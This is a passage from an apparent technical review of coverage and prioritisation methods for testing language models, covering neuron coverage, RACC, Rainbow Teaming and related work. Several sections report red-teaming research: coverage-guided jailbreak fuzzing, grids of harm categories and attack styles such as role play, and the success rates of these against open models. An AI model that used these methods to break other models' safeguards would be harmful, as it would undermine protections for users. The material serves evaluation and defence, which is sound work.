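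They measured coverage on 1,500 ordinary requests, then added 500 prompts of a single kind and measured it again. The added prompts were paraphrases of requests already in the set, harmful requests in plain words, or jailbreaks that put harmful requests into templates. They argued that a good measure should hardly change with paraphrases but rise sharply with jailbreaks.

On the attention layers, neuron coverage rose by an average of 3.16% with the paraphrases and 15.23% with the jailbreaks. These are increases relative to the starting value. In Llama 2, for example, coverage went from 0.51 to about 0.53 with the paraphrases and to about 0.61 with the jailbreaks. The other measures gave mixed results:

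| Measure (attention layers, average of four models) | Paraphrases | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 3.2% | 6.2% | 15.2% |
| Top-k neurons | 7.5% | 11.3% | 17.4% |
| Top-k patterns | 33.0% | 24.6% | 33.0% |
| Clusters of activations, as in *TensorFuzz* | 24.1% | 23.3% | 45.9% |
| NLC | 2.8% | 1.7% | 44.0% |

Top-k patterns are the distinct combinations of most-active neurons, and almost every prompt produces a new one. In two of the models, the 1,500 ordinary requests produced exactly 1,500 patterns. Adding 500 prompts of any kind therefore adds about 500 patterns, a 33% increase. When Yan, Tao and colleagues tried the same measure on classifiers, it did little more than count images.

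The 500 plain harmful requests added only about 370 patterns, which suggests that about 130 of them were repeats. This is plausible because a collection of jailbreaks may put the same request into several templates. If so, the other figures in that column are probably a little low too.

Jailbreaks raised neuron coverage even when the number of prompts stayed the same. When Zhou and colleagues replaced 500 of the ordinary requests with jailbreaks, keeping the total at 1,500, coverage was 10.7% higher than at the start. Replacing them with plain harmful requests left it almost unchanged. The result depended on the layer, though. On the feed-forward layers, adding plain harmful requests raised coverage by 2.4% and adding jailbreaks raised it by 3.0%, so the two had nearly the same effect there.

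Jailbreaks raised NLC by an average of 44%, but the increase varied even more between models, at 109% in OPT and 5% in Llama 2. Zhou and colleagues preferred plain neuron coverage and top-k neurons because their results varied less from model to model.

### Is it the wording?

Unlike an ordinary request, a jailbreak asks for something harmful, usually comes in an odd and elaborate template, and may get the model to misbehave. Of these differences, only the misbehaviour is a fault in the model.

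The plain harmful requests raised coverage by 6.2%, so the harmful subject alone probably doesn't account for the 15.2% rise. The rest could come from the template or from the misbehaviour, and the results for individual models suggest that the template matters a good deal. Pythia had no safety training for a jailbreak to defeat, yet it had the widest gap of the four models, with coverage rising by 24.1% for jailbreaks and 7.5% for plain harmful requests. Zhou and colleagues suggest that unusual templates and instructions may explain the gap in models without safety training. They also counted all 500 jailbreaks towards coverage on every model, although some presumably failed on the models with safety training.

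Testing harmless requests in the same templates could settle the question. If a jailbreak template wrapped around a request for a soup recipe raised coverage by 15%, the measure would be responding to the template.

Whatever the cause, the difference is large enough to help detect jailbreaks. Zhou and colleagues trained a small classifier on 2,500 ordinary requests and 2,500 jailbreaks. Its only input was the number of active attention neurons in each block, which for OPT means 12 numbers per prompt. Its accuracy averaged 93.61% over three models and six collections of prompts. On Llama 2 it scored 93.92%, compared with 76.80% for the best alternative they tried, which grouped prompts by their hidden states.

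The classifier also worked on kinds of jailbreak that were not in its training data. It caught all 50 prompts from a method that uses elaborate instructions, and 77% to 88.5% of those from a method that adds a nearly nonsensical suffix. But it wrongly flagged 4.5% to 18% of the harmless questions in TruthfulQA, a collection about common misconceptions. If most users send harmless prompts, most alarms would be false at that rate. Zhou and colleagues did not compare the classifier with one trained on the text of the same 5,000 prompts, or on their length alone, so it is unclear whether the neuron counts add any information beyond what is in the wording.

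Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran effectively the opposite experiment in *RACC*, which develops coverage criteria based on safety concepts. They started with harmful requests and added either harmless prompts or successful jailbreaks. On one benchmark, averaged over three models, the harmless prompts raised neuron coverage by 0.56% and the jailbreaks raised it by 0.21%. NLC rose by 8.45% and 1.19%, respectively. In both experiments, coverage rose most when the new prompts were unlike those already in the set, whether or not they were dangerous.

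### Errors and harmless noise

Ren and colleagues tested more directly whether coverage responds to faults, by comparing inputs that cause errors with equally odd inputs that don't. Lei Ma, one of the colleagues, had worked on *DeepGauge*, so the study partly tested his own earlier measures.

For each classification task, Ren and colleagues took 5,000 texts that the model labelled correctly and made two altered versions of them. In one, small changes to letters or words left the model's answer the same, as when "How" became "Htow". In the other, an attack program made similar changes until the answer was wrong. In one example, misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" changed the model's judgement of whether two questions meant the same thing. They then added each altered set to the originals and measured how much coverage rose, using seven measures at a total of 11 settings, on three types of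 transformer.

The harmless changes raised coverage by an average of 4.6 percentage points, and the error-causing ones raised it by 4.8. Nearly all of the increase that a tester might have attributed to errors would therefore have appeared without them.

The paper is inconsistent about the exact gap, but none of its figures would be large enough to help a tester. The abstract gives 0.32%. In the results section, the totals over 33 cases are 2.757 for harmless noise and 2.849 for errors, a gap of 0.28 percentage points per case. The entries in the table add up to a gap of 0.23.

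The gap is probably not due to chance, since it was statistically significant in 16 of the 26 cases where coverage still had room to rise. It was also wider in decoder-only models, the design behind most chatbots, where neuron coverage at the highest threshold rose by 4.1 points with texts that caused errors and by 1.9 points with harmless changes. But the gap may reflect the amount of editing rather than the errors themselves. The attack programs keep editing until they succeed, so the texts that cause errors may contain more changes than the harmless ones.

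Ren and colleagues tested models dating from 2018 to 2023 with 12 million to 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They found much the same pattern across these sizes, but that is limited evidence about far larger models. Also, most of the errors they studied were wrong labels, and a made-up fact or a harmful answer might look different inside a network.

The measures did better as indicators of variety. Ren and colleagues compared 5,000 distinct texts with two repetitive sets, one of 5,000 texts and one larger, made by repeatedly altering a small sample of the distinct texts. A measure passed if it ranked the distinct texts first, the larger repetitive set second and the smaller one last. The order was correct in 26 of 33 combinations of measure and model on classification tasks, and in 18 of 22 on translation and summarising. A random order would be right one time in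 six. Several of the failures came from NLC and its variant, and others from plain neuron coverage at low thresholds, where coverage of BERT had already reached 100%.

A second test checked whether the measures ranked 5,000 texts from two classes above 5,000 from one class, and those above 2,500 from one class. They did in 30 of 33 cases. A tester with labelled data can count the classes directly, as with images. Ren and colleagues suggest using coverage to choose a varied sample of unlabelled texts before paying people to label them. That seems reasonable, but they did not check whether a comparison of the texts themselves that takes less computation would work as well.

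Their results seem to conflict with those of Zhou and colleagues because the two groups varied different things. The jailbreaks were unlike anything in the starting set, and coverage rose sharply. The misspelled texts were all close copies of texts already in the set. They differed mainly in whether the model got them wrong, which coverage could barely detect. A rise in coverage is therefore good evidence that new tests differ from the old ones but poor evidence that the model fails on them. It is also weak evidence that the tests are adequate, since a model can make mistakes on familiar kinds of input.

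### Novelty as a guide for a search

A measure of novelty could still help a fuzzer, as branch coverage helps AFL, and Zhou and colleagues tried this on a small scale. They gave GPT-4 five jailbreaks to rewrite, used the rewrites that raised coverage most as the next seeds, and continued for five rounds. In the fifth round, the coverage-guided search produced 32 successful jailbreaks against Llama 2, while a search with randomly chosen seeds produced 12. The guided search already led by 6 to 2 in the first round, when both searches were apparently still rewriting the original five, so some of its lead was probably luck.

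Xie, Song and colleagues (2024), in *LeCov*, built a fuller system with nine criteria. (Their lead author is Xuan Xie, while Xiaofei Xie led the work on DeepHunter.) All nine follow the model as it writes its answer:

- Four criteria describe attention heads, the units that work in parallel within an attention layer. Each head's output is a list of numbers, which Xie and colleagues summarise by its mean, its variance, its skewness (how lopsided the values are) or its kurtosis (how much they include extremes). They divide the range of each summary into sections and count the sections that tests reach.
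- Three criteria count neurons that exceed a threshold at any step of the answer, that exceed it at more than a set number of steps, or that are among the most active in their layer at any step.
- Two criteria measure uncertainty. They count the sections reached by the average likelihood of the output or by its entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens.

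The first of the neuron criteria, instant hyperactive neuron coverage, is the original neuron coverage extended over time:

$$\mathrm{IHNC}(X,h)=\frac{|\{\,n\in N : \phi_n^t(x)>h \text{ for some } x\in X \text{ and some step } t\,\}|}{|N|}$$

Here X is the set of tests, N is the set of neurons, h is the threshold, and φ is the output of neuron n at step t of the answer to x. A neuron with outputs of 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0 over four steps of an answer would count as covered at a threshold of 0.5. It would not count under the second criterion, which requires repeated activity, because it crosses the threshold only once.

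The fuzzing loop takes a prompt from a queue and changes it by replacing, deleting, inserting or swapping words, or by adding punctuation. The model answers, and a judge model checks the answer for falsehood or toxicity. If the answer is bad, the program records the prompt as a failure. If the answer is acceptable but coverage has risen, the prompt goes back into the queue. Unlike GPTFuzzer, this loop can therefore build on a prompt that produced new neuron activity but no bad answer.

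Xie and colleagues compared the loop with a version that queued prompts at random and with two versions of AutoDAN, a genetic search originally designed to find jailbreaks. On Llama 2 7B, coverage-guided tests produced a bad answer 76% of the time on average, compared with 57% for the baselines. On Vicuna, another open model, the figures were 49% and 43%. The random queue is the most useful comparison because it differs only in the rule for keeping prompts. On one set of factual questions, 60% of its tests on Llama 2 produced a bad answer, compared with 86% for the instant neuron criterion.

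That is a large difference, but some of the failures may not be real. Deleting or swapping words can change what a question means, so an answer that looks false may be a fair response to a damaged prompt. Ren and colleagues avoided swapping words for this reason, giving the example of "I saw a man with a telescope" becoming "I saw a telescope with a man". Xie and colleagues used the same alterations in both queues, but the guided one might have favoured the more badly damaged prompts, since those are likely to produce unusual activity. It is also unclear how the instant criterion could steer a search for long, because in a separate experiment on Llama 2 7B, 1,000 tests generated from a single category of question had already covered 91% of the neurons.

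Ren and colleagues ran a similar search with gentler changes, such as synonyms and different tenses. From 1,000 starting texts, they generated 10,000 new ones by each method and counted how many the model got wrong:

| Guidance | Errors in 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|
| None (random changes) | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Neurons above their recorded maximum | 1,801 |
| Neurons outside their recorded range | 1,815 |
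| All three | 2,045 |

The 3.35% gain from guidance reported in the paper's introduction matches nothing in this table. The abstract's figure of 4.56% is the difference between the first and last rows in percentage points. In relative terms, the combined guidance found 29% more errors, so Ren and colleagues understate the increase when they call it slight. Plain neuron coverage found 15 more errors than random changes, a difference that could easily be chance.

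It is less clear that coverage caused the larger gain. The unguided method seems to have altered only the original texts, while the guided search could also alter texts it had already changed. Texts with several changes are more likely to cause errors, regardless of why the search kept them. This would also explain the poor result for plain neuron coverage. If coverage soon reached its maximum, as it did in one of DeepHunter's runs, the search would have stopped keeping new texts and become much like the unguided one. A random queue like the one in *LeCov* would have tested this explanation.

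Xie and colleagues also used their criteria to prioritise tests, ranking them by the coverage each achieved alone and selecting the top 5%, 10% or 15%. They compared this with random selection and with three established methods that select the inputs on which a model's answer is least certain. They conclude that their criteria usually did better than these baselines, but the best criterion changed with the model and the dataset.

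On Vicuna, for example, the criterion that requires repeated activity had the lowest error on all three sets of factual questions, at 0.44 to 0.48, compared with about 0.5 to 0.6 for random selection. But on prompts meant to draw out toxic text, it did worse than random selection, with an error of about 0.95 compared with about 0.84.

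## Can coverage be measured over meanings instead of neurons?

A rise in neuron coverage can show that new prompts differ from old ones, but not how. If a tester has 500 prompts about fraud, a prompt about weapons and a request for a soup recipe could both activate new neurons, but the tester might want only the one about weapons. Zhou and colleagues adapted neuron counts to language models, as did LeCov. Other researchers instead count concepts, categories of risk or sentences in a written specification, and check how many the tests reach.

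### A map of pictures

The idea had a forerunner in image testing, *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks* by Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl. They object that neuron coverage depends too much on a network's design. Some networks use neurons whose output is always above 0, so at a threshold of 0 a single picture activates nearly all of them. An equally accurate network whose neurons have outputs from −1 to 1 would score much lower on the same tests. They also repeat an old argument about ordinary software that tests derived from a program's structure can miss a feature the programmer forgot to write.

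They therefore measured coverage over the inputs alone. They trained a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which the first compresses a picture into a few numbers and the second rebuilds the picture from them. Similar pictures get similar numbers, so the numbers work like coordinates on a map. Byun and colleagues divided each coordinate into k sections, each containing the same number of training pictures, and counted the combinations that the tests reached:

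$$\mu(A)=\frac{|\{\rho(q(x)) : x \in A\}|}{k^d}$$

Here A is the test set, q(x) gives the d coordinates of picture x, and ρ finds the section that each coordinate falls in. With two coordinates and ten sections each, the map has 100 cells. In a demonstration, Byun and colleagues used 45 handwritten digits, deliberately leaving out every 2 and 6, and covered 34 cells. When they used the second network to turn empty cells back into pictures, some came out as 2s and 6s, which made it clearer what to add than a list of idle neurons would have.

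The map was less reliable at finding failures. The experiment used seven coordinates to select up to 10,000 pictures from a large pool, with each picture covering a new cell. For networks that steer a car, 31% to 65% of the selected pictures exposed errors, compared with 16% to 17% of randomly chosen ones. For digit classifiers, the map did worse than random selection, with 7% to 8% of its pictures exposing errors compared with about 11% of the random ones.

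### Directions for harmful requests

Wei and colleagues do something similar with the hidden states of a language model. Their set of criteria, RACC, works in four steps:

1. Choose about 100 harmful prompts, spread evenly over the kinds of harm to be tested. This is the calibration set.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record the hidden state at a middle layer.
3. Use principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the directions along which these hidden states differ most. Keep the first 64.
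4. Run the model on the test prompts, measure how far each one lies along each direction, and count what the set as a whole covers.

The measurement in the last step is a projection:

$$f_j(x)=v_j^{\top}\big(h(x)-\mu_0\big)$$

Here h(x) is the hidden state for prompt x, μ₀ is the average hidden state of the calibration set, and v_j is direction j. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, the average was (1, 2) and the direction was (0.6, 0.8). A prompt with hidden state (5, 6) differs from the average by (4, 4), so its projection is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 4, or 5.6. This exceeds the default threshold of 5, so the prompt covers the direction.

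RACC has six criteria, three of which are neuron measures translated to the new unit:

| Criterion | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Safety feature coverage | Directions on which at least one prompt exceeds the threshold |
| Top-k feature coverage | Directions that are among the two strongest for some prompt |
| Feature intensity coverage | Sections reached, with ten sections per direction |
| Semantic cluster coverage | Clusters of similar calibration prompts that the tests reach, out of 32 |
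| Pairwise concept coverage | Pairs of directions that a single prompt activates together |
| Cluster boundary coverage | Clusters with at least one test prompt unusually far from the centre |

Wei and colleagues wanted the criteria to follow three principles. Paraphrases of harmful prompts already in the test set should not raise coverage, and neither should harmless prompts. Successful jailbreaks should raise it, and by more than the same number of ordinary harmful requests. This was the purpose of the experiment in which neuron coverage had risen more with harmless prompts than with jailbreaks. They also added paraphrases and further harmful requests. The table compares RACC with the average of five neuron measures on two benchmarks, averaged over three open models with about 7 billion parameters:

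| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | Neurons, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neurons, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful requests | +5.8% | +8.8% | +11.0% | +7.9% |
| Paraphrases | +1.7% | +7.8% | +6.7% | +21.7% |
| Harmless prompts | +0.8% | +21.6% | +2.7% | +43.3% |
| Successful jailbreaks | +7.7% | +9.6% | +17.9% | +12.9% |

RACC is clearly less sensitive to harmless prompts than the neuron average. The neuron average is a weak baseline, though, partly because plain neuron coverage started at 99% to 100% and had almost no room to rise. RACC also increases with the range of subjects: it was 52% higher for 100 prompts from ten categories of harm than for 100 prompts from two, while the neuron average was only 1% higher.

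The evidence on jailbreaks is much weaker. Wei and colleagues also varied the settings of each criterion on one model, Vicuna 7B, which gave 36 combinations of criterion, setting and benchmark. They write that jailbreaks consistently added more coverage than ordinary harmful requests, but in their tables this happened in only four of the 36. RACC therefore seems useful for removing padding from a test set, but its score gives little indication of whether the prompts will succeed.

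Some of the directions correspond to recognisable subjects. The prompts furthest along one direction ask how to make weapons, and those furthest along another concern self-harm. But the calibration set contains only harmful prompts, so the directions reflect how these prompts differ from each other, not how they differ from harmless ones. On ORBench, the prompt that added most to the pairwise criterion asked how to protect user data from hackers, a question a model should simply answer. It activated 24 directions, and therefore 276 of the 2,016 possible pairs.

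### What the calibration set decides

RACC did not work properly with only ten calibration prompts, and jailbreaks raised coverage less than paraphrases did. Twenty prompts restored most of the expected order, and results improved up to 100 prompts, the largest number tried.

The subjects of the calibration prompts also affect the scores. In another experiment, Wei and colleagues took all the calibration prompts from two categories of harm, then scored test sets of 100 prompts. Sets drawn from two other categories scored 25% lower on average than sets drawn from the calibration categories.

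They reasonably take this as a sign that RACC measures the concepts it was calibrated on. But it also means that a tester gets less credit for testing a harm that the calibration set omits. A test set with no prompts from the intended categories still kept three-quarters of the score, so a fairly high score does not show that the tests addressed the intended harms.

Like neuron coverage, RACC needs access to the model's hidden states. Wei and colleagues tested it on models of up to 13 billion parameters, so its behaviour on much larger models is unknown.

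### Features from sparse autoencoders

Sixty-four directions are a coarse summary of what a model might represent about harm. A sparse autoencoder gives a finer one. It is a network that learns to convert a hidden state into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and to reconstruct the hidden state from that list. Each position in the list is called a feature, and ideally responds to one recognisable pattern in the text.

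Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, use these features as a unit of coverage. They first have a language model pick out the features relevant to a task, then find which of them a large reference collection of text activates. Coverage is the share of those features that a smaller dataset also activates:

$$\mathrm{FAC}=\frac{|F_{\text{data}}|}{|F_{\text{reference}}|}$$

If the reference collection activates 200 relevant features and the dataset activates 150 of them, coverage is 75%. The other 50 have written descriptions, which a language model can use to write examples meant to activate them. On an instruction-following test, training on 2,000 examples made this way worked about as well as training on an existing set of 300,000. Li and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.95 between a dataset's coverage and the performance of models trained on it.

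These results are promising for features as a unit of coverage, but they concern training data. Examples that train a model well for a task may not expose its failures. Before testers could rely on feature coverage, someone would still have to show that, among test sets of equal size, those with higher coverage find more faults.

### Filling a grid

Testers can measure coverage over meanings without access to a model's internals, because they can write down the categories themselves. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes a search method, MAP-Elites, that suits this approach. The user chooses two or more properties and divides their ranges into a grid. The program then alters existing solutions at random, works out which cell each result belongs in, and keeps the best one found for each cell.

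In *DeepHyperion*, Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues (2021) used the method to test a digit classifier and a steering network. One of their grids arranges digits by how bold the strokes are and how many breaks they have, and each cell holds the picture the classifier misread most badly or came closest to misreading. Human assessors proposed the properties, and the researchers looked for a way to compute each one. Their measure of breaks correlated with people's ratings at 0.90, but their measure of smoothness correlated at only 0.05, so an axis labelled "smoothness" would have measured something other than what people mean by the word.

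*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applies the grid to jailbreaks. One axis has ten categories of risk, such as fraud or self-harm, and the other has ten styles of attack, such as role play or misspellings. The program takes a prompt from one cell and has a language model rewrite it to fit another, favouring cells where it has had little success. A judge model compares the answers produced by the new prompt and the cell's current prompt, and the program keeps the prompt that produced the more harmful answer. GPTFuzzer rewards every success equally, whereas Rainbow Teaming gains little from another success in a cell that already has an effective prompt.

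After 2,000 rounds, GPT-4 judged that about 92% of the 100 prompts in the grid worked against two Llama models, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. GPT-4's verdicts matched human ones on 81% of a sample of answers, close to the 83% agreement between people. The automatic judge did less well on a grid that Samvelyan and colleagues built for cyberattacks, where it counted every prompt as a success while a human expert accepted between 80% and 94%, depending on the model.

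Reusing earlier prompts helped the search reach difficult cells. In a version that looked for trivia questions a model would get wrong, the program filled 97% of the grid, compared with 90% when it wrote each question from scratch.

However, a full grid of 100 prompts can represent fewer than 100 weaknesses, because the categories overlap and one effective prompt with minor changes can fill many cells. Samvelyan and colleagues discard a rewritten prompt if it is too similar to its parent. Removing this filter raised the success rate against one model from 92% to 99%, but it also raised a score for shared wording among the prompts from 0.42 to 0.79, on a scale of 0 to 1. A tester who counted only successful cells would have preferred the less varied set.

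Retraining gives some idea of how far the prompts generalise. Samvelyan and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to refuse 1,200 prompts from twelve grids, and the success rate of 300 prompts from three other grids fell from 92% to 0.3%. When they repeated the whole search on the retrained model, the success rate reached 39%. This figure is more informative because the new search could find weaknesses that remained after retraining, whereas the 300 prompts were made for the old model. However, the new search used the same categories and styles, so it could not test resistance to other kinds of attack.

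Later versions, such as Ferret and Ruby Teaming, were mostly attempts to make the search faster or more varied. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) lets each cell hold any number of prompts. Against Ministral 8B, it collected more than 10,000 prompts, while the original method kept 100. With one set of starting prompts, its success rate was 95.6%, compared with 54.4% for the original. The 95.6% counts only the highest-scoring prompt in each cell, chosen from about 100 on average, so part of the gain may come from having more prompts to choose from.

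The extra prompts also don't increase coverage of the grid, which still has the same cells. They may include more kinds of attack within a cell, but Dang and colleagues measured variety only after reducing the collection to one prompt per cell. By that measure, it was about as varied as the original.

### Requirements in a programming request

Sometimes the list of things to cover is already written down. In *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, 2026), a programmer describes a function in plain language and a language model writes it. The paper treats each sentence of the description as a requirement and measures how many requirements the tests address. The tests check the code, not the language model that wrote it.

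In one of their examples, the model must write a function that averages the whole numbers from n to m, rounds the result and converts it to binary, but returns −1 if n is greater than m. Suppose the model leaves out the −1 case, which is the kind of omission Byun and colleagues had in mind. Two ordinary tests, such as 1 to 5 and 7 to 13, will pass and run every line of the faulty code, giving 100% statement coverage. A third test with n = 7 and m = 5 runs no new lines, but it reveals the fault because the code returns a binary zero instead of −1.

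To match tests with requirements automatically, Tambon and colleagues ask a small open model whether a test follows from the description. They record the model's surprise, H, which is low when it gives "yes" a high probability. They then adjust the model's attention so that it gives more weight to one requirement, and ask again. Test T covers requirement R_i if this lowers the surprise by enough:

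$$H(T \mid \ldots R_i^{+} \ldots) - H(T \mid \mathcal{R}) < \tau$$

Here 𝓡 is the full set of requirements, the plus sign marks the requirement with extra attention, and τ is a threshold at or just below zero. If the probability of "yes" rises from 0.5 to 0.8, for example, surprise falls from 0.69 to 0.22. Attention is an imperfect guide to what a model uses, as Tambon and colleagues acknowledge, so some matches will be wrong.

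They tested the measure on faulty programs written by a language model and controlled for the number of tests, which early work on neuron coverage had failed to do. With three tests per program on the benchmark HumanEval+, going from no coverage to full coverage raised the estimated chance of detecting a fault by 39 percentage points with one matching model and by 15 with another. On LiveCodeBench, which has harder problems, the gains were 7 and 9 points.

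In another experiment, they took programs with faults that a first set of tests had missed and asked GPT-4.1 nano to write more tests. They showed it either the code with the unexecuted lines marked or the description with the uncovered requirements marked.

| | Faults | Found with code coverage | Found with prompt coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 88 | 16 (18%) | 43 (49%) |
| LiveCodeBench | 68 | 16 (24%) | 39 (57%) |

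The coverage measure may not explain all of this large difference. With code coverage, the new tests made 61% of the faulty HumanEval+ programs behave wrongly but detected only 18% of the faults. When a test triggered a fault without detecting it, the test's expected answer was wrong, perhaps because the model had worked it out from the faulty code. A model that reads the description is less likely to make this mistake, even if the uncovered requirements are not marked. Giving the model the unmarked description would have separated the effect of the description from the effect of the marking. Code coverage also found nine faults across the two benchmarks that prompt coverage missed, so there is a case for using both.

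### Full coverage of an incomplete list

All these measures divide by a total that someone has chosen. Suppose a tester picks three risks and three styles of attack, and tries 20 prompts in each cell. The invented numbers below are harmful answers out of 20:

| | Plain request | Role play | Misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Weapons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harassment | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Coverage is 100%, and the model failed twice in 180 attempts. If the model also gave dangerous medical advice to most people who asked, the table would be the same, because the tester did not think of medical advice. Adding an empty row for it would lower coverage to 9 of 12 cells, or 75%, and also adding an empty column for long conversations would lower it to 9 of 16, or 56%, with the same model and the same tests. Coverage can also rise without new tests. A tester who had skipped harassment would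 have covered 67% of the original grid, but could report 100% by merging harassment and fraud into "harm to others".

Mouret and Clune list the fixed set of cells as a drawback of their method, and Samvelyan and colleagues suggest that later versions might discover categories automatically. But learning the categories from data doesn't remove the problem, since the data can have gaps too. The map of digits revealed the missing 2s and 6s only because its training pictures included them. Wei and colleagues accept that RACC inherits any gaps in the benchmarks that supply its prompts, and Li and colleagues count a feature only if their reference collection activates it. A written specification can also be incomplete. The description of the averaging function doesn't specify what to do if n is a word, so tests could reach full prompt coverage without checking that case.

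Testers can reduce the risk of missing a subject by comparing lists drawn up by different people and by reading real conversations that fit none of the categories. Neuron measures might help find these conversations by flagging unusual prompts, but a person would still have to read the prompts and decide whether they need a new category.

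## Can testers learn as much from fewer tests?

Every category a tester adds to a grid means more prompts to run and more answers to judge, and both are expensive with a language model. *tinyBenchmarks* (Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) cites figures of over 4,000 GPU hours, or more than $10,000 in fees, for running one model through HELM, a broad collection of language benchmarks. Judging the answers costs extra, especially when it takes an expert, such as a security analyst who can tell whether a program is vulnerable.

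### Ranking tests by uncertainty

With image classifiers, running the network is cheap and labelling the pictures is not. Engineers could therefore run every picture first and then decide which ones to label. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019), in *DeepGini*, proposed starting with the pictures for which the network spreads its probability most evenly over the classes. The score for a test t is

$$\xi(t)=1-\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_{t,i}^2$$

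where p_{t,i} is the probability that the network gives to class i, out of N classes. This is the chance that two labels drawn at random from those probabilities would differ. With three classes, a prediction of (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) scores 1 − (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.64), or 0.34. A prediction of (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) scores 0.64, so a person should label that picture first.

Researchers compare such rankings by the average percentage of faults detected (APFD), which is high when the misclassified inputs come early. A random order scores about 50%. On the MNIST digits, Feng and colleagues report 98.4% for DeepGini and between 2.3% and 65.8% for the coverage measures. The 2.3% figure is hard to believe, since it would mean the ranking put nearly all the misclassified digits at the very end. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, got about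 50% for the same coverage measure.

Their replication, which used 32,200 trained models, is the better guide. It confirmed that DeepGini beats neuron coverage. DeepGini scored 98.2% on MNIST, 70.9% on small colour photographs and 73.5% on film reviews, while most neuron measures did little better than a random order. But ranking inputs by the probability of the top class, lowest first, worked just as well. The two methods had identical scores on the film reviews because there were only two classes, so one probability determines the other.

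Weiss and Tonella also found that the original experiments overstated DeepGini's performance by including adversarial examples. An attack usually makes the smallest change that causes the classifier to choose a wrong class, which leaves the probability spread over several classes, and DeepGini measures that spread. When they instead used digits with realistic damage such as blur and noise, its score was 87.8%. Newer methods add other signals. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026), for example, combines uncertainty with a measure of how unusual an input is for its class, and reports the best ranking in 14 of 18 comparisons with 23 other methods.

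### When the answer is text

A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, not to the meaning of a whole answer. Suppose someone asks for the capital of France, and the model starts with "Paris" half the time and with "The", as in "The capital is Paris", the other half. DeepGini applied to the first token would give 0.5, the highest possible score for two options, although both answers are right and mean the same thing. Token entropy, one of LeCov's two measures of uncertainty, has the same weakness.

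A model can also assign a very high probability to a false answer. *Inv-Entropy* (2025) describes token probabilities as greatly understating uncertainty. Ranking tests by uncertainty fails when the model assigns higher probabilities to its wrong answers than to its right ones. Equal overconfidence about every answer would not change the order. Many commercial services also hide the probabilities and the neuron activity that LeCov used to prioritise tests.

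One substitute is to ask the same question several times, group the answers by meaning and measure how widely they spread over the groups. This is called semantic entropy:

$$\mathrm{SE}=-\sum_{c}p_c\ln p_c$$

Here p_c is the share of answers in group c. If seven of ten answers agree, two others agree with each other and one differs from the rest, the entropy is 0.80. If all ten agree, it is 0. *Toward Automated Validation of Language Model Synthesized Test Cases using Semantic Entropy* (2024) reports that this measure beat basic entropy at spotting invalid software tests written by a language model. That is encouraging, but ranking tests of the model itself is a different task. A tester can also reword the prompt each time and compare the answers, much as in metamorphic testing. Both methods overlook a model that is consistently wrong, and both reduce the number of answers to judge but require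 running the model more often.

Yoon, Feldt and Yoo (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications*, avoided the extra runs by ranking inputs before the model had seen them. Their method repeatedly picks the input least like those already chosen. One version measures similarity by how well two texts compress together, since similar texts share material that a compression program stores only once.

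They tested it on 46 tasks with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The compression version raised APFD by an average of 7.24 points over a random order, but results varied widely by task. APFD rose from 48.3% to 82.6% on a task about following directions and fell from 49.9% to 35.6% on one set of logic puzzles. Variety helps only if the failures are among the unusual inputs, and a tester may not know in advance whether they are.

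### Failures that five answers miss

Because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, testers also have to decide how often to repeat each prompt. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) collected five answers to each of 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark, and then 150 answers to each in a separate run. For Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, the share of unsafe answers was 7.50% in the first run and 7.54% in the second, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer doubled, from 771 to 1,554. Five answers per prompt were enough to measure the overall rate but missed about half of the prompts that could produce an unsafe answer.

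Sampling every prompt 150 times takes a lot of computation, so Broadwater and Broadwater tried to predict which of the 4,923 prompts with five safe answers would fail later. They used the results of the first run to train a small program to predict risk from a prompt's wording and meaning, then ranked the 4,923 prompts by predicted risk. The top tenth contained 25.4% of the 790 prompts that later failed, compared with the 10% expected by chance. For Gemma 3n E4B, another small model, the figure was 18.7%.

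The trained program was barely needed for Qwen, since ranking prompts by their similarity to prompts that had already failed would have found 24% of the hidden failures. This rule is easy to use, but it will tend to find more failures of kinds already known.

Some of the 790 may also be mistakes by the automatic judge. It agreed with a person on only 80% of 200 answers, and its false alarms add up over 150 answers.

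### Finding failures or measuring how common they are

Tests chosen to expose failures give a misleading failure rate. Suppose a tester has 100,000 inputs and can label only 100. The model has low confidence on 10,000 of the inputs and gets 40% of them wrong. It has high confidence on the other 90,000 and gets 2% wrong, so the true failure rate is 5.8%.

| How the tester spends 100 labels | Failures found, on average | Uncorrected failure rate | Typical error after correction |
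|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 6 | 5.8% | 2.3 points |
| 80 on unsure inputs, 20 on confident ones | 32 | 32% | 2.9 points |
| 28 on unsure inputs, 72 on confident ones | 13 | 13% | 1.7 points |

The correction is to work out the failure rate in each group separately and weight it by the group's share of all inputs:

$$\hat{\theta}=\sum_{g}\frac{N_g}{N}\cdot\frac{s_g}{n_g}$$

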